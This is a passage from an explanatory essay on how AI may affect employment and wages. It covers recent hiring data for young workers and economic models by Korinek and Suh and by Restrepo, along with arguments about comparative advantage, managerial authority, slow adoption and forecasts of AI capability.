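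Changes since then are harder to attribute to AI. In the year to the first half of 2026, web development's share of all postings fell 2.0 percentage points, the largest drop of any category, while mobile development's rose 2.3 points, the largest gain. AI can write code for both, so the shift may instead reflect clients wanting more apps and fewer websites, or describing similar projects differently. These figures are also shares of one marketplace, so they cannot show how many freelancers have lost work or whether companies now do that work with their own staff.

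### Low unemployment with fewer junior hires

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, low by historical standards. But hiring had stalled, and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month (HRD America 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI over three and a half years, or about 5,000 a month, in an economy with roughly 160 million payroll jobs.

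Even that count is uncertain. Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather blame AI for a layoff than admit hiring too many people after the pandemic. The count also leaves out jobs that firms do not refill when workers leave.

Unemployment can stay low even when junior hiring falls sharply, because the workers concerned are a small group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022, which is fewer than six workers in every hundred. If their numbers had grown by 10 percent instead of falling by 11, total employment in the sample would be at most about 1.2 percent higher. The difference would be smaller in the country as a whole, where exposed occupations are less common.

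Not everyone who misses out on these jobs becomes unemployed. A graduate who hoped to be a financial analyst but works in a café counts as employed, and one who goes back to college and is not looking for a job counts as outside the labour force. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses, so total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent.

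Existing staff can keep their jobs while beginners find fewer openings. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, ten of whom leave each year, and it normally replaces them with ten beginners. If it hires only five, its workforce shrinks by 5 percent without any dismissals, but openings for beginners fall by half. Something like this seems to be happening across the United States, where both hiring and departures have slowed since 2022 for workers of all ages.

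Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They reasoned that graduates' unemployment is highest in summer, and that 2026 might be the first year in which workplaces used enough AI to affect it. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees.

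Fairlie and Wu then also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not classified as unemployed. This raised the rate for recent graduates by nearly two percentage points, but the broader rate still did not increase significantly in 2026. Their results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence against a slow decline in the quality of graduates' jobs, which an unemployment rate does not measure.

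The general slowdown in hiring may explain part of the payroll gap. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later. A slowdown hurts a 22-year-old who needs a first job more than one who has had a job since 18, even if AI plays no part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree, though their sample of the youngest workers is small and its numbers fluctuate. A recovery in general hiring would help settle the question, because beginners in exposed occupations should recover along with everyone else if AI is not the cause.

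## Arguments about AI that can do nearly every task

The employment figures so far come from years in which every occupation still had tasks that people had to do. The distinction between jobs and tasks is reassuring only while that remains true. Nobody has yet observed an economy in which AI can do nearly every task, so the only evidence about one comes from models, forecasts and arguments, which are weaker than payroll records or a randomised trial.

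### From 90 percent to all of it

Amodei has made both the best-known gloomy prediction and one of the best-known hopeful ones. In May 2025 he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). A year later he made his remark about everyone doing the remaining 10 percent of a job, adding that this 10 percent would expand to fill people's working time and make them about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, 2026). By June he was gloomier again, saying that enduring job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" (Business Today, 2026).

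Both predictions can be right, at different stages. If people do only a tenth of the original work, each worker produces ten times as much, and customers must buy ten times as much to keep everyone busy. If AI then takes over nine tenths of what is left, customers must buy a hundred times the original amount. Once AI does everything, extra demand creates no work for people. Amodei did not say how long people would keep doing the last 10 percent. He warned at the same event that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption".

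Workers may become more valuable until shortly before they lose the job, as a reader of Imas's essay warned. In the O-ring model, a person who has fewer tasks does each of them better, so pay can rise as automation advances. But the employer also saves more by automating the last task. In the earlier example, automating one of twenty tasks saved a firm at most $600,000 a year, but automating the only task left saved $12 million. If scarcity has meanwhile doubled the workers' pay, the saving is $24 million a year, and a firm that spends $10 million on the system recovers that in five months.

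Pay might stop rising before then. Gans points out that once full automation becomes credible, the employer has a better alternative to the worker, so the effect on wages is harder to predict. Either way, rising pay is poor evidence that a job is safe.

Restrepo (2025) shows in *We Won't be Missed* that how abruptly pay falls depends on whether automation has been held back by a lack of capability or by the cost of computing. Suppose a firm pays an accountant $100 an hour for the one task that no software can do. If a breakthrough lets software do an hour of that task with $30 worth of computing, competition cuts her wage to $30 at once. Now suppose that software could already do the task but needed $200 worth of computing. Her wage stays at $100 until the computing cost falls to that level, then declines gradually with it. Workers would have much more warning in the second case.

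Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation in O\*NET for which usage records show Claude handling every task. McCrory also found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. These findings describe mid-2026, though, and if pay and employment hold up until AI can do every task in an occupation, the findings would look much the same shortly before both collapsed.

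### Why this time could be worse

New kinds of work have employed many people, but AI might also be able to do the new work that appears next. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform every task people can), argue that most new tasks are new combinations of old ones. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. If AI can do each component, it can probably do the combination as soon as someone invents it.

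People who lose work usually move to a job that draws on similar abilities. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarises why Amodei doubts that workers displaced by AI could do the same. When finance shrinks, its workers move into consulting, law or management, but AI would affect all of those fields at the same time.

Strong bundles of tasks might not help either, because they are protected by the cost of dividing work between a person and a machine. In the call-centre example, if software could handle the delicate part of a call for $1, as it already did the routine part, the whole call would cost $2 instead of $10, and there would be no hand-over cost. Firms can also design a workplace from the start to run without people. Imas and his co-author mention "dark warehouses" abroad, which run around the clock with very little human labour and look nothing like ordinary ones.

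New companies could build their work around AI faster than old ones could reorganise. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of the main positions, notes the worry that competition from such companies would speed up layoffs elsewhere. A bank that prefers to retrain its staff may not have time if a rival with a tenth of the staff undercuts it.

The speed of change matters because the usual remedies take years. Anthropic (2026), which sells AI, concedes in its economic policy framework that if AI becomes a general substitute for labour, there may be no realistic mix of retraining and job matching that would restore full employment. Whether AI will become such a substitute is disputed. Tawil expects therapists, judges, builders and food service workers to be fairly safe for now, even if AI takes over much office work.

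### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh put some of these arguments into a model. They divide work into tasks far smaller than O\*NET's and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do them. Automation starts with the tasks that need the least. Machines eventually do all the work if there is a limit to how complex human work can be; otherwise, some tasks always remain for people. The table shows how wages changed in simulations of four versions of the model.

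| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
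| Burst of automation | Many tasks fall quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages can fall sharply even when there are still tasks that no machine can do. The simulations start with machines doing about 61 percent of tasks. The model's equations imply that, if the stock of machines never grew, wages would reach their lowest point, about 64 percent below their starting level, once machines could do about 82 percent of tasks. By then, displaced workers would have crowded into the remaining 18 percent until their work was worth no more than a machine's.

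Investment can prevent this. More machines produce more of everything machines can make, which raises the value of the tasks only people can do. Wages therefore depend on whether firms build machines faster than automation spreads. With the values used in the simulations, and if some tasks always remain for people, long-run wage growth is fastest when the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 9 percent a year. If it shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, wages collapse. In this model, moderately fast automation is good for workers, but automation that is too fast is dangerous.

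Korinek and Suh chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, so the 9 and 18 percent are not estimates of what a real economy could withstand. The model also assumes that everybody works at whatever wage the market sets, so it predicts pay but not the number of jobs. In a real economy, unemployment would replace part of the fall in pay, because many people would be unable or unwilling to work for 64 percent less and minimum-wage laws would rule out some of those jobs.

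### When computing sets the wage

Restrepo makes stronger assumptions, that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Energy and food production are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does every type of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

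People still earn something, because their work saves computing that firms can use elsewhere. For a worker who competes with AI,

wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

If a unit of computing produces $2 of output and an hour of the accountant's work would take 15 units, she earns $30 an hour. Someone doing supplementary work that AI has not taken over earns less than this formula gives, because otherwise firms would automate that work too.

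Wages then stop rising with the economy. If all the work people do is equivalent to 100 units of computing and computers supply another 100, workers receive half of all income. If computers supply 9,900 units, workers receive 1 percent and the computers' owners receive the rest, even if workers' pay in dollars has not changed. Restrepo concludes that if half of all people stopped working in such an economy, "we would not be missed".

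Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, in whose model workers lose most of their pay. Much of the difference comes from the starting point. Restrepo compares the future with an economy in which human skill is the only resource, while Korinek and Suh start from one in which workers already earn more because they work with machines. People in a zone without AI would have to compete with AI firms to rent machines, land and energy, and Restrepo accepts that his argument fails when other resources are scarce. Korinek and Suh's starting point is closer to the present economy, so Restrepo's claim about total wages is the weaker part of his case. Even if total wages held up, some workers could still lose a large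 share of their pay.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often argue that people will have work even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version of this argument in which people are to AI as ants are to people. The ants could still be useful trading partners, because the more capable party's time is better spent on other tasks.

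For example, suppose a unit of computing can produce either $100 worth of medical research or an hour of tax advice. Using it for tax advice costs $100 in lost research, so an accountant who charges less than that for the hour keeps the work, however good the AI is. If computing becomes so plentiful that another unit would produce only $20 worth of research, she has to charge less than $20. Comparative advantage therefore implies that people will still have work, but not that they will earn enough to live on.

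Restrepo's argument does not reserve any essential task for people. He explains that if research kept growing while the amount of some other essential work stayed fixed, the economy would become unbalanced, so AI would have to do that work too. People could continue to work alongside it, but they would be paid only what the computing they save would cost.

How well scarce computing protects workers depends on how much computing their jobs require, which nobody knows. Restrepo cites estimates that the economy's computers can perform 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Taken literally, these estimates imply that all those computers could match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But AI does not have to imitate a brain to do the same work. Korinek and Suh note that a computer needs one operation for a sum that may take a brain the equivalent of billions. Computing for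 tasks like that already costs too little for scarcity to protect the people who do them.

### Authority and customers who want a person

Garicano argues in Silicon Continent that much of what managers do is not a task in the usual sense. A company's engineers, lawyers and marketing staff want different things, and somebody has to decide who loses. A building contract may set a completion date but not cover what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. The person who settles such conflicts needs information that people share only with someone they trust. People are also more willing to accept a decision they dislike if the person who made it can be fired or sued when it goes wrong, and an AI system has no career or reputation to lose.

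Garicano accepts that AI could acquire this standing in principle, but notes that company registers, professional licences and courts took centuries to develop. The obstacle may be smaller than that history suggests, because a company can accept liability for its software, as the maker of IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the eye, already does.

Authority also protects few jobs compared with the number of people who work under it. A firm might need one accountable manager for work that once took 200 people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) presents a model in which AI can make a layer of management unnecessary and leave each remaining manager in charge of more. The paper does not predict total employment, but its result shows that organisations could keep human authority with fewer managers. Garicano's argument therefore gives more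 reason to expect that people with authority will keep their pay than that the number of jobs will hold up.

Imas, as summarised by Garicano, argues that as AI makes ordinary goods and services cheaper, people have more to spend on things they value partly because a person provides them, such as teaching, care and live performance. In experiments, buyers paid extra for something that others could not have, but this premium was half as large when a machine had made the item. If customers insist on a human, AI cannot push the price down, so their demand would support wages as well as employment. Korinek and Suh reach a similar result for "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society might choose to keep for people. In their model, wages keep growing if there are enough of these jobs, even when full automation is technically possible.

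The experiments concern a premium on exclusive goods and do not show that care and performance could employ most former office workers. If millions of people moved into such jobs, they would compete for work and pay could fall. Demand also depends on customers having money. If most income goes to the owners of computers, demand for services such as personal chefs may depend on how many of those owners want them.

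Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers will last where AI is much better. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, is available at any hour and never gets tired, and asks whether people would still insist on a human. Some probably would, but the preference is likely to last longer in live music than in medicine, where few parents would refuse a more accurate diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch.

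### Slow adoption

Even very capable AI affects employment only when organisations use it. Tawil reports that Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. Factories needed more than forty years to reorganise around electricity, and companies now keep data in old, incompatible systems that an AI worker cannot simply start using. Reliability is another obstacle, because if a system is right 99 percent of the time and nobody knows which 1 percent is wrong, somebody may still have to check all of its work.

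Slow adoption supports employment and wages while it lasts. It gives people time to retire or retrain, and in Korinek and Suh's model it gives investment time to keep up with automation. But it only postpones the question of what people will do if AI can eventually do everything.

Some of the evidence for a long delay has also quickly gone out of date. Tawil cites the Remote Labor Index, on which the best system in March 2026 completed 4.17 percent of freelance projects to a professional standard. By July the best rate was about 16 percent. The comparison with electrification may mislead too, because factories had to be rebuilt for electric motors, while more capable AI can do some of the work of installing itself. AI can't as easily remove other obstacles by itself, such as liability, licensing and distrust.

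### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of jobs

Forecasts of when AI could do most office work range from about a year to more than a decade. Silicon Continent reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants and other people who work at a computer. Korinek and Suh based their 5-year and 20-year scenarios on Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that artificial general intelligence might arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043.

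Tawil describes a similar range of expectations. People who fear large job losses expect AI to handle the great majority of tasks in most white-collar professions within about ten years, while sceptics expect it to do worse than people on many long, complex tasks for at least that long.

The two groups disagree mainly about whether current methods can keep improving. The first group points to heavy investment and the chance that AI will speed up AI research. The second group replies that today's models do not keep learning from feedback as a new employee does, and that they perform badly in situations unlike their training data. Because the forecasts differ so widely, a plan that depends on any one date is risky.

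Predictions of when AI will be able to do nearly every task are not forecasts of unemployment. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be more capable than everyone within one to two years, but he allowed one to five years for it to "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs. A disrupted job may also change without disappearing.

Economists tend to expect a longer delay between advances in AI and their economic effects. Tawil cites a survey in which academic economists, on average, expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 without dramatically changing economic outcomes. In July 2026, McCrory said he did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, but he did not rule out a much larger change if AI begins to automate innovation.

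American unemployment is still far below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei warned of in May 2025, but the period he gave runs until May 2030.
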